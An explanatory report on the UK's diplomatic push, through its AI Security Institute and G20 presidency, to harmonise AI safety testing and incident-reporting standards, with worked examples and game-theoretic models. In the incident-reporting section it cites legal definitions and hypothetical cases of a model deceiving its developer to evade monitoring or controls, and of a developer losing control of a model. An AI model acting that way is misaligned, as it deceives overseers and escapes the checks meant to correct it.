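# How a leading state uses diplomacy to harmonise AI safety standards and build influence

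## What the UK is trying to do, and the argument behind it

An AI safety standard is a shared specification, voluntary or binding, for testing, securing, reporting on or overseeing advanced artificial intelligence. Most of these standards are new, countries are writing them at different speeds, and a few governments are trying to get others to adopt their methods. A government that tries this is a leading state, whether or not others follow it, and the governments it engages are its partner states. Leading states mostly use diplomatic tools: summits, joint testing, agreements between two countries and work in standards bodies.

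The United Kingdom has sought international agreement on AI safety since 2023, and Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has promised to put it at the top of the G20's agenda. On 30 November 2026 he called for international agreement on four "guardrails", listed in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The fourth, which is less specific, is that the public should have grounds for confidence that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

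Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. In the meantime, the government is offering other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is also due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

### Frontier AI and how governments test it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers keep changing. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A rule written for today's frontier will therefore soon concern models that no single company controls.

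Governments learn about these models mainly through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes how these tests work. The cheapest kind is an automated set of questions. Experts write a marking scheme, a second AI model grades the answers, and the testers check its grades against those of human experts. In an agent evaluation, the model gets software tools and a longer task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists probe the model's abilities and safeguards. An uplift study compares people using the model with people using existing tools such as internet search.

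AISI planned to run these evaluations in tiers. A light automated round would take a week or two, including reporting. Worrying results would lead to more manual work, and a large jump in capability would lead to several weeks of expert red teaming, perhaps with an uplift study.

This leaves testers to decide how hard to work to draw out a model's best performance, whether to compare it with human experts or novices, and whether those people may go online. Two competent institutes could decide differently and report different results for the same model, which is one technical reason for wanting common methods. Even with a common method, test results would not amount to a safety certificate. AISI thought the science "too nascent" for that in 2024, and its tone on the wider problem has not softened since. In de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*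 (2026), its directors briefed Burnham on the growing risks. The institute believes that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

### AISI and its American counterpart

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, around the time of the AI summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, as part of a wider change in British AI policy that year. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*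 lists the risks that Kyle put at the centre of its work: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle still acknowledged the older worry about AI escaping human direction, writing in a letter to Parliament about the institute that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

AISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. It gets access by agreement, often before a model's public release, and this has given the government information it could use. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from general release because of its skill at finding software flaws, but let a small group of users, including AISI, test it. Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses* reports that AISI found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any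 earlier model. Ministers passed this finding on to companies. Their letter, Kendall and Jarvis's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), warned that AI could now do hacking work that had once required rare expertise.

The arrangement's weakness became apparent five months later. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the leader of the Liberal Democrats asked Burnham about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In correspondence the UK Parliament published that month, an MP asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough or was considering statutory requirements.

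By its own account, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. The larger figures in circulation also cover other work. The November statement from the Prime Minister's Office refers to "another £500 million" from the Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The £500 million covers the testing of frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. AISI's share is presumably the additional £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which previewed the same Budget in October. If so, the institute gets a little under a quarter of the £500 million, for testing, research and the development of technical standards. The October package also included £165 million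 for biosecurity and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", neither of which goes to AISI.

The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute. The US Department of Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in its June 2025 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, and it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, its duties include making voluntary agreements with developers, conducting unclassified evaluations of national security risks, and defending American interests in international standards.

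### From shared words to binding law

Standards differ in how firmly they bind, and it helps to picture a ladder with four rungs.

The most basic level is shared vocabulary, meaning agreement on what the words refer to. AISI measures uplift against what people can do with existing tools such as internet search. If another country's institute measured it against people with no tools, the two institutes' uplift figures would not be comparable. Even the name of the subject now varies. American agencies have begun to write "SI", for super intelligence, which is President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

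The next stage is best practice, which is voluntary guidance on how to do a job well. In July 2026 an international network of government testing institutes completed its first guidance document on evaluation. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces that document. CAISI is also developing best practice. Its draft guidance on measuring uplift, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

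A formal standard is a text that a recognised standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has adopted under its published procedure. One AI example, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. An auditor can certify that a company meets these requirements, but the certification doesn't establish whether a particular model is dangerous. Using a formal standard is voluntary unless a contract or a law requires it. Writing one usually takes years, which is slow for a technology whose most advanced systems change within months.

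Binding law is the strongest form of AI safety standard. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, and regulators can fine those that do not comply.

Testers may work out a practice, a standards body may turn it into a formal standard, and a legislature may then cite that standard in a law, though many texts never advance at all. Each level is generally harder to reach than the one below and harder to reverse, so a claim that two countries have "aligned" their standards means little unless it specifies the level. Two governments that share a glossary have given up almost nothing, while two that have passed the same law are bound by it, at least until one of them repeals it.

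### Why the UK is an instructive case

The UK is a middle power, a country with technical or diplomatic weight that is neither the United States nor China. Its strength is in testing AI. Britain's testing body has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, CAISI, which receives $10 million a year, although ABC News describes the UK as "far less celebrated for its frontier technologies".

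In most other respects the UK's bargaining position is weak. It has roughly 70 million people, against some 450 million in the European Union, so a developer that disliked British rules would lose much less by leaving the UK than by leaving the EU. The leading American and Chinese developers answer to other governments. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner, Alphabet, is American. In the announcement from HM Treasury, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, expressed concern about this dependence, saying the country could not "afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas".

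The UK also has no dedicated AI statute to hold up as a model. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Two years later Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, was still urging the government to deliver it. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government intends to pass, covers essential services, data centres and IT providers, but does not regulate frontier models as such. Without such regulation, AISI depends on the goodwill of companies that many people now want the state to regulate. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

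These weaknesses make the UK a useful case. When a state with a huge market gets others to copy its rules, it is hard to tell whether they were persuaded or simply wanted to keep selling there. The UK has much less market leverage, so expertise and diplomacy probably deserve more of the credit if partners adopt British methods. The same weaknesses also limit what the UK can do alone. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the G20 presidency gives the UK a chance to lead, but that it needs the support of the United States and China.

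### The argument in four premises

The argument for a government in this position to spend money and diplomatic effort on other countries' AI standards has four premises. The version below is a reconstruction from government statements, and ministers might well word it differently.

1. Divergent standards leave gaps or duplicate costs. The same model reaches users in many countries, so a danger that one government tests for may go unnoticed in another, while a developer facing several incompatible tests has to pay for each. The AI Security Institute reasons in a similar way when it argues that, as AI spreads globally, the approach to evaluating it must spread too.

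2. Engagement can bring partners to a common standard. The UK acts on the assumption that shared information and joint technical work will change what other governments do. Its renewed agreement with Canada, the subject of the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), covers evaluation practice, technical standards and possible staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and Burnham's offer of AISI's expertise takes the approach to more countries.

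3. The state that supplies the standard gains lasting influence. Once other institutes have trained their staff on a method and built software around it, they have reason to stay with it and to listen to whoever writes the next version. British statements mostly hint at this, as when the AI Security Institute lists "to shape global policymaking" among its aims, whereas the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* is blunt about an American version: "Whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem will set the global standards".

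4. Partners gain more than they give up. They obtain test methods, warnings about new models and access to specialists, all of which would be expensive to build alone, and in return they accept some limits on their freedom to design their own rules. The UK has little means of forcing anyone to join, so the strategy needs partners to see the exchange as a good one.

The conclusion is that the UK should use AISI's expertise and its own diplomacy to bring other countries to common standards, preferably ones it helped to write. Only the third premise supports that preference. A government with no interest in influence could accept the other three and be content with a good standard from Singapore or Brussels. The third premise is also in tension with the fourth, because a supplier's lasting influence can take a choice away from the country using the standard.

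## What harmonisation means, and when it makes AI safer

The UK's first premise is that divergent standards leave gaps or duplicate costs. Harmonisation is one of several remedies, which differ in what they require of the countries involved.

Suppose two countries test new models for hacking ability, one with 50 tasks and the other with a different 80. Harmonisation means making the content of the two standards the same or nearly the same, so both countries might end up using one list of 60 tasks and one marking scheme. Under mutual recognition, each country would keep its own test and accept a pass on the other's. In an equivalence decision, one government unilaterally judges that a foreign rule meets the aims of its own, and it can later change its mind. With interoperability, the countries keep both tests but make them compatible, perhaps through a common format for results, so that a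 developer can prepare one file of evidence for both. The tests might also become similar simply because both teams read the same research, which is unprompted convergence and not an achievement of a leading state.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) treats harmonisation and interoperability as effectively one concept, a simpler set of rules. For a government they differ a good deal, because harmonisation obliges at least one country to rewrite its standard, while the alternatives mostly leave existing standards alone. Trade law treats them separately. Under the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, members are to base their product rules on international standards where suitable ones exist, which is harmonisation. They are also to consider accepting different foreign rules as equivalent, and to accept other countries' test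 results where possible. The equivalence clause reappears almost word for word in *UK-India CETA Chapter 7*, part of the UK's trade agreement with India. Both versions of the clause commit governments only to "positive consideration", which leaves the decision with each government.

### What countries can harmonise

Countries can harmonise vocabulary, measurement methods, risk thresholds, the duties of developers, or enforcement, and they can agree on one without agreeing on the next. Two governments might define uplift in the same way but measure it differently, one with biology students and the other with trained virologists. If both used students, they could still disagree about whether a 20% improvement is dangerous. If they agreed that it was, one might require the developer to notify the government while the other banned the model's release. Even if both imposed the same duty, they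 might enforce it differently.

Chemical regulators deliberately harmonised only their testing methods. Since 1981 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. It requires a government to accept safety data from another participating country if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. The OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* explains that countries keep the right to set their own levels of protection. One government can therefore ban a chemical while another permits it, even if both accept the same toxicity study.

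The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives large developers a common duty to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but lets each developer choose the capability thresholds in its own framework. The law also requires any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report serious incidents, but its fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) argues that a reporting duty with an essential element missing cannot work in practice, and contrasts such duties with EU data-protection law, which has a deadline, a named authority and fines. By that measure, California's reporting duty is close to voluntary for smaller frontier companies.

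### Incident reporting as a hard case

Few people object in principle to quick incident reporting, one of Burnham's guardrails, but the existing rules differ in ways that would be awkward to reconcile.

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury;
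- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

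New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has almost the same definition. The state amended the law to bring it closer to California's, which could make compliance easier for developers working in both states, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. However, New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), that period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. Both states also require developers to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and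 Education (RAISE) Act*.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already occurred. The EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for an infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. While the incident is unresolved, the signatory must update its report at least every four weeks, and it must file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

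The table applies these rules to four invented incidents, each involving a model that all three cover.

| Incident | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | No report | No report | 5 days |
| A model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, which raises catastrophic risk, but no harm follows | 15 days | 72 hours | Probably no report |
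| A developer loses control of a model and a person dies | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days |
| A model's cyber-attack irreversibly disrupts a power grid, with $200 million of damage and no injuries | Probably no report | Probably no report | 2 days |

The EU column involves some interpretation. The code sets a deadline for reporting stolen weights without mentioning injury, but it also adopts the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which depends on harm. A deceptive model that harmed nobody would probably count as a "near miss", and the code calls for data on near misses only as part of a report on something else. SB 53 even defines "critical safety incident" in two different ways. Under the definition in its whistleblower section, the theft of weights also counts if it leads to property damage.

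A single reporting rule would give a developer one definition, one deadline and one form. Congress has considered this for the United States. A House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft would also override them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). If either draft displaced the states' reporting rules, the developer would face a federal rule or none in their place, but would still have to report to the EU.

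Both state laws already provide for recognition. California may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal text instead, and any failure to do so violates state law. New York has the same arrangement but also requires simultaneous copies of the federal reports. This would spare developers much duplicated work without any legislature having to rewrite a definition. However, only federal texts qualify, so neither state could designate a British reporting rule, however strict. A British method could enter only indirectly, for instance through federal guidance or an international standard that developers build into their published frameworks.

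Interoperable forms would change the least. Each authority would keep its own trigger and deadline, but the developer would fill in the common fields once. California requires the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The EU code's initial report also covers the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the planned response. In draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) aimed to align EU reporting with the OECD's common framework "wherever possible", and the UK and Canada also want interoperable standards. Even with a shared form, California still wouldn't hear about the stolen weights, because its law doesn't require the developer to report the theft.

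So it matters which differences governments try to remove. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues that several ways of categorising incidents can usefully coexist because they answer different questions. But conflicting legal definitions cause friction, because a legal definition determines what a company must do.

### Three different tests or one shared test

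Using the same pre-release test in every country can make a dangerous flaw more likely to go undetected. Suppose three countries each run a different test that misses a certain flaw 20% of the time. If the misses are independent and the countries share their findings, the flaw goes undetected only when all three tests miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If the countries rely on one shared test, the flaw goes undetected 20% of the time, or 25 times as often.

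The shared test is cheaper. Suppose each test costs £1 million and one model in a hundred has the flaw. The two additional tests cost £2 million and catch a flaw that a single test would have missed in 0.192% of models (1% × 19.2%). They are worth the money if an undetected flaw would do more than about £1.04 billion of damage. Delay can cost more than the tests. If the countries test one after another and this adds four weeks at £5 million a week, the break-even damage rises to about £11.5 billion, which is a good reason to test in parallel. More tests also mean more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5% of safe models, three tests will together flag about 14%.

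This result depends heavily on the assumption that the tests fail independently, which is probably too generous. Government testers read the same research and often use similar tools. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the flaw is of a kind that all three tests miss for the same reason, while each test still misses 20% overall. Outside this shared blind spot, each test then misses about 11.1% of the time, and the chance that all three miss is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111³, or about 10.1%. The extra tests still halve the risk, but the break-even damage roughly doubles. With a 5% blind spot, the flaw escapes all three tests about 5.4% of the time. If the countries instead pooled their £3 million and got one shared test that missed only 5%, it would do slightly better than the three separate ones.

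Some evidence suggests that rules written separately can have the same blind spots. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed a framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and tested it on ten incidents. They also compared existing laws and found that both the EU's AI Act and SB 53 mostly respond to confirmed harm and treat incidents one at a time. One of their cases was the Grok chatbot's production of sexualised deepfakes, which peaked at around 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might rate only two or three on a five-point severity scale, so a law applied to each image separately could miss the whole episode. The researchers used the ten incidents to test their own framework, and based their criticism of the two laws on a reading of the texts. That reading is fairly easy to check, and SB 53 does define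 catastrophic risk in terms of "a single incident".

The arithmetic also assumes that countries share what they find. If they don't, a country whose own test misses 20% of the time stays exposed 20% of the time, whatever its neighbours discover. The law may not allow sharing. California's SB 53 lets the state send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. New York's law is looser and allows transmission to "other governmental entities".

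### Recognition and the weakest tester

Mutual recognition preserves different tests, but each model may still face only one of them. Suppose the three countries' testers now miss the flaw 10%, 20% and 50% of the time, and each country accepts a pass from any of them. A developer can take its model to the weakest tester and then release it in all three countries. The most careful country's chance of missing the flaw rises from 10% to 50%, although its own rules haven't changed. The developer might choose the weakest test simply because it is the quickest, without acting in bad faith or even knowing the miss rates. Faveri and colleagues call this kind of behaviour "venue shopping" and list preventing it among the purposes of consistent rules.

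A common minimum standard for testers limits the damage. If the countries recognised only testers that miss no more than 20% of such flaws, no country's exposure could exceed 20%. They could check this by giving each tester the same set of models with planted flaws. The World Trade Organization's agreement includes a less exact version of this idea. Before accepting foreign results, a government may want to satisfy itself of the tester's "adequate and enduring technical competence", and it may still carry out spot checks. In the chemicals system, inspectors from other countries evaluate each national laboratory-monitoring programme every ten years. Ten years would be far too long for AI, because a tester's methods can go out of date between one model and the next.

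### How far the case for common standards goes

The best evidence on the cost of duplicated testing comes from chemicals. The OECD estimates that testing one new pesticide ingredient costs about €21.5 million. From industry surveys, it estimated that without its chemicals programme, a second country would reject 35% of the test data on new pesticides and 30% of the data on industrial chemicals, forcing companies to repeat the tests. It calculates that the programme saves a net €309 million or so a year. The OECD is assessing its own programme, but the estimated savings are more than 35 times the costs, so the programme would still save money even if the estimate were far too high. The saving for AI is likely to be smaller, because AISI's lightest round of testing was meant to take only a week or two, and its results soon go out of date, whereas data on a chemical can stay useful for decades.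 *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that AI companies would prefer some harmonisation between safety institutes, which is plausible even if it would save them only modest sums.

How harmonisation affects regulatory gaps depends on what governments agree. If California, New York and the EU harmonised on only the events that all three already cover, the death would be the only incident in the table still reportable, but if they included every event that any of them covers, all four incidents would be reportable. Negotiators working by consensus will tend towards the shorter list, because any one of them can refuse an addition. A minimum standard partly solves this by letting governments add their own requirements, but developers must then comply with each government's additions and so lose some of the saving from harmonisation.

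Comparable evidence is a stronger argument for harmonisation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that red-teaming reports and benchmark scores are hard to verify or reproduce when their methods are not standardised. Institutes could share a core set of tasks so that their results are comparable, and add their own tests to keep some of the protection that varied testing provides.

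The most serious objection to harmonisation is lock-in. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Faveri and colleagues note that copying an existing rule is simpler but entrenches the rule. For example, New York's definition of a frontier model has the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's. If California updates its threshold, New York's won't change until New York acts. A formal international standard could be even harder to change, and the OECD warns that consensus may slow as more countries take part and the issues become more complex. Lock-in can also favour large companies. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for ISO-like protocols in AI governance, warns that standards may shut out smaller firms and those from the Global South unless compliance is cheap and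 the process is open.

Review dates help if they cover the right provisions. From 1 January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and their developers. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, and the department's recommendations take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

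Uniform rules also end useful experiments. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, count the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents among New York's marked departures from California's law. From January, many of the same companies will report nearly the same kinds of incident to the two states on different timetables, and regulators elsewhere should gradually be able to learn whether a three-day report is useful or mostly blank. A single federal rule could end the comparison before they find out. But the comparison is informative only because the two states share a definition, so agreement on vocabulary can make experiments with different duties more useful.

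This favours doing as chemical regulators did, agreeing on common methods first and leaving thresholds to each government, at least until there is more evidence about which thresholds make sense. The network of government testing institutes has also started with methods, in its guidance on evaluation practice. Common methods are easier to agree on partly because they look technical, but they are not neutral. If two countries both restrict models that give more than 20% uplift, which models they restrict will depend on whether they measure uplift against internet search or against no tools.

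## Why it matters whose standard is chosen, and what lets a state lead

Two governments may agree that they need a common way to measure uplift and still disagree about whose method to use. The government whose method they choose keeps its software, trained staff and archive of comparable results, while the other has to start again.

The political scientist Stephen Krasner analysed this kind of conflict in a 1991 article on global communications, covering broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and satellite remote sensing. He thought states could choose among several arrangements that would all be better than none, but each arrangement favoured different states. The arrangements lay on the Pareto frontier, where no state can gain without another losing. This differed from market failure, the problem scholars had tended to think international agreements solved, in which all states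 miss out on a gain until a well-designed institution lets them have it. Clever design is of little help in choosing between points on the Pareto frontier, and Krasner argued that relative power usually decided the matter.

States shared out the radio spectrum with little conflict before the 1970s, when they mainly wanted to avoid outcomes that were bad for everyone. New technologies then changed states' interests and relative power, and states began to fight over who got what. In broadcasting and remote sensing, where power was very unequal and states disagreed on basic principles, no international regime formed and the stronger states did as they pleased. Krasner accepted that institutions were necessary where states had to coordinate, but he thought bargaining power explained which institutions they got.

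### A game with two standards

Suppose a leading state and a partner each have their own standard for testing AI models. The table shows how much each would benefit, in invented points, with the leader's points first.

| | Partner uses the leader's standard | Partner uses its own standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader uses its own standard** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Leader uses the partner's standard** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

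Both governments prefer matching standards, because even the less favoured one then gets 2 points instead of 1. But the leader wants the top-left cell and the partner wants the bottom-right. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive coordination game. Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes*, recalls that the political scientist Jack Knight used such games to argue that power matters more to how social rules emerge than most economists think.

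If the governments choose at the same time without talking, they can easily end up without a common standard. Besides the two matches, the game has a third equilibrium, in which each government insists on its own standard with a probability of 75%. Each then expects 1.75 points whether it insists (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4) or gives way (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1), so neither has a reason to change. They match only 37.5% of the time, and each does worse on average than the 2 points it would get from a match on the other's standard.

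The government that commits first gets the standard it prefers. If the leader commits to its own standard, the partner can only choose between 2 points and 1, so it adopts that standard and the leader gets 4. If the partner commits first, the leader gets 2. The two governments' points total 6 whichever standard they share, so the partner loses the 2 points that the leader gains by moving first. An announcement alone isn't enough, because the partner must believe that the leader won't change its mind. That is easier to believe once the leader has trained staff, built software or passed a law.

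Once the partner has adopted the leader's standard, it will not abandon it on its own, because its payoff would fall from 2 points to 1. It would prefer that both countries switch to its own standard, but the leader would lose the 2 points the partner gained, so the partner could not profitably pay the leader to agree. If the switch also cost each country half a point in retraining and new software, the two would lose 1 point overall. Even a better standard would then have to be worth more than 7 points in total to displace the existing one.

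### When another power offers an alternative

If another power offers the partner a rival standard worth 2.5 points, the partner will refuse the leader's standard, which is worth only 2. The leader can still win the partner back with compensation worth at least 0.5 points, perhaps in the form of training or computing time. Giving exactly 0.5 leaves the leader with 3.5 points, compared with the 1 point it gets without a match.

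The leader could instead change the standard so that it is worth at least 2.5 to the partner, and may lose less by doing so. If adding tests in the partner's language makes the standard worth 0.2 points less to the leader and 0.6 more to the partner, the partner accepts and the leader keeps 3.8.

The rival offer also changes what the leader would accept. Without compensation or changes, the partner's standard is now the only shared standard that both governments prefer to their alternatives. It gives the partner 4 points and the leader 2. A leader that feared this outcome would give up as much as 2 points to avoid it, so a partner with a good alternative can ask for much more than the minimum of 0.5.

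If the partner had already adopted the leader's standard when the rival offer arrived, and would lose 0.6 points by leaving, the rival standard would be worth only 1.9 to it after that loss, and it would stay. A leading state therefore has a reason to move early, and a partner that expects better offers has a reason to ask for easy exit terms before it signs.

### What the game leaves out

In the game, both governments know what each standard is worth, but with AI tests they often don't. Suppose the partner's 2 points are the average of two equally likely outcomes, 4 if the leader's test catches the dangers that matter and 0 if it misses them and creates false confidence. A partner that waits a year to find out will adopt the test only in the good case and otherwise stay at 1 point, for an average of 2.5. If it can't easily leave after adopting, it does better to wait as long as the delay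 loses it less than half a point. The leader can reduce this hesitation by making exit easy, but it then gives up some of the lock-in that made moving first valuable.

Domestic politics is missing as well. A partner's testing institute might prefer the British method while its trade ministry prefers whatever its largest export market uses. The leading state's companies and voters can undo its commitment after others have begun to rely on it.

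With more than two countries, the order in which they join matters. Suppose the leader's standard is worth 2 points to a partner when only the leader uses it, and each additional user adds 0.25. A partner with an alternative worth 2.5 would refuse to join first, but after three others had joined, it would get 2.75 and accept without compensation. The leader therefore has to offer early partners more than later ones, and a rival power that signs up the early partners first would also find later partners easier to attract.

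### Five sources of leverage

A government needs a way to get others to take its first move seriously. A large domestic market is one way, because foreign companies that want to sell there have to meet its rules, whatever their own governments think of them. Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the EU had spread its regulations this way without needing other states' cooperation.

Regulatory capacity is the ability to write detailed rules, monitor companies and punish violations. Bach and Newman's *Even Giants* examines it alongside market size, comparing financial securities and personal data. In the game, regulatory capacity makes the leader's commitment credible, because a partner has less reason to wait for a rule to collapse if the leader has the staff and legal powers to enforce it.

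Technical expertise makes the leader's standard more valuable to the partner. If British help with testing raised that value from 2 points to 2.6, the partner would turn down the rival standard worth 2.5 without further payment. But expertise is hard to keep exclusive, because anyone can use a published method and another government can hire the people who wrote it.

Access to developers lets a government test a model before release and warn others about it, as AISI did with Mythos. Anthropic's reported decision to withhold a later model suggests that voluntary access can disappear quickly. Partners may also make their own agreements with developers.

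Chairing a forum helps a government to move first, because the chair can set the agenda and often circulates the first draft. One example is the banking supervisors' committee in Basel, founded in 1974. Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, found that British or American officials had chaired it for 19 years, Dutch and Italian officials for four years each, and German, French and Japanese officials not at all. London and New York were also the dominant financial centres, so it is hard to tell how much the chair added to British and American influence. The UK's G20 presidency lasts only a year, and every member has to accept the result.

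Of these five, only market size and regulatory capacity work well on companies or governments that would rather refuse. The UK has a relatively small market and only some of the regulatory capacity. Its expertise, access and turn as chair mostly help with governments that are already fairly willing.

### Bradford's conditions, applied to the EU and the UK

The "Brussels effect" is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU through the market. Bradford gives five conditions for it: a large market, regulatory capacity, the political will to make strict rules, regulatory targets that cannot easily move elsewhere, and products or conduct that are costly for companies to vary by country.

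The EU clearly meets the first condition. The UK meets it weakly because it has less than a sixth of the EU's population, though it is a wealthy market that most developers would not want to lose.

The EU and AISI have different kinds of capacity. The EU's AI Office has legal powers over general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other uses of AI. AISI may be as good as any public body at testing models, but it has no legal powers over them.

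Political will matters because only a comparatively strict rule has much effect abroad. A company that already meets a stricter rule elsewhere doesn't have to change anything. The AI Act was strict by the standards of 2024, because it bans several practices and places heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk. New York is stricter on at least one point, with a shorter deadline for reporting a fatal loss of control. The UK has no comparable rule for frontier developers.

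The fourth condition is what Bradford calls inelastic targets. Investors can move capital to a country with looser rules, but consumers mostly stay where they are. Rules about AI products sold to people in Britain or the EU therefore have a fairly immobile target. AISI's pre-release tests don't, because a developer can refuse one without losing any British customers.

The last condition, non-divisibility, is the hardest to judge for AI. If a developer had to change a model early in training to satisfy one country, maintaining a separate version for other countries would be expensive, so it would probably sell the compliant version everywhere. A label, a content filter or a notice to users is much easier to confine to one country. If an AISI test led a developer to retrain a model, users everywhere could benefit even though the UK had no law on the subject, but a filter added only for British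 users would not help anyone else.

Website tracking shows that companies can treat users differently by region when they want to. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) measured tracking on 525 popular sites from different countries. Visitors in Germany and Spain encountered 50.5% fewer connections to trackers than visitors outside the EU. About 28% of the sites showed cookie banners in every country, which the researchers interpret as a moderate Brussels effect. Many others limited the protection to the EU, a pattern the researchers call a "Brussels shield".

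### What happened to the forecast for AI

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2022 when the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively forecast that parts of the Act would spread beyond the EU in two ways. Companies would sell EU-compliant products elsewhere (a *de facto* effect), and governments would pass similar laws (a *de jure* effect). They thought the *de facto* effect was especially likely for some high-risk systems, such as medical devices and certain software for managing workers, and less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They also expected the EU to have more influence than the US or China.

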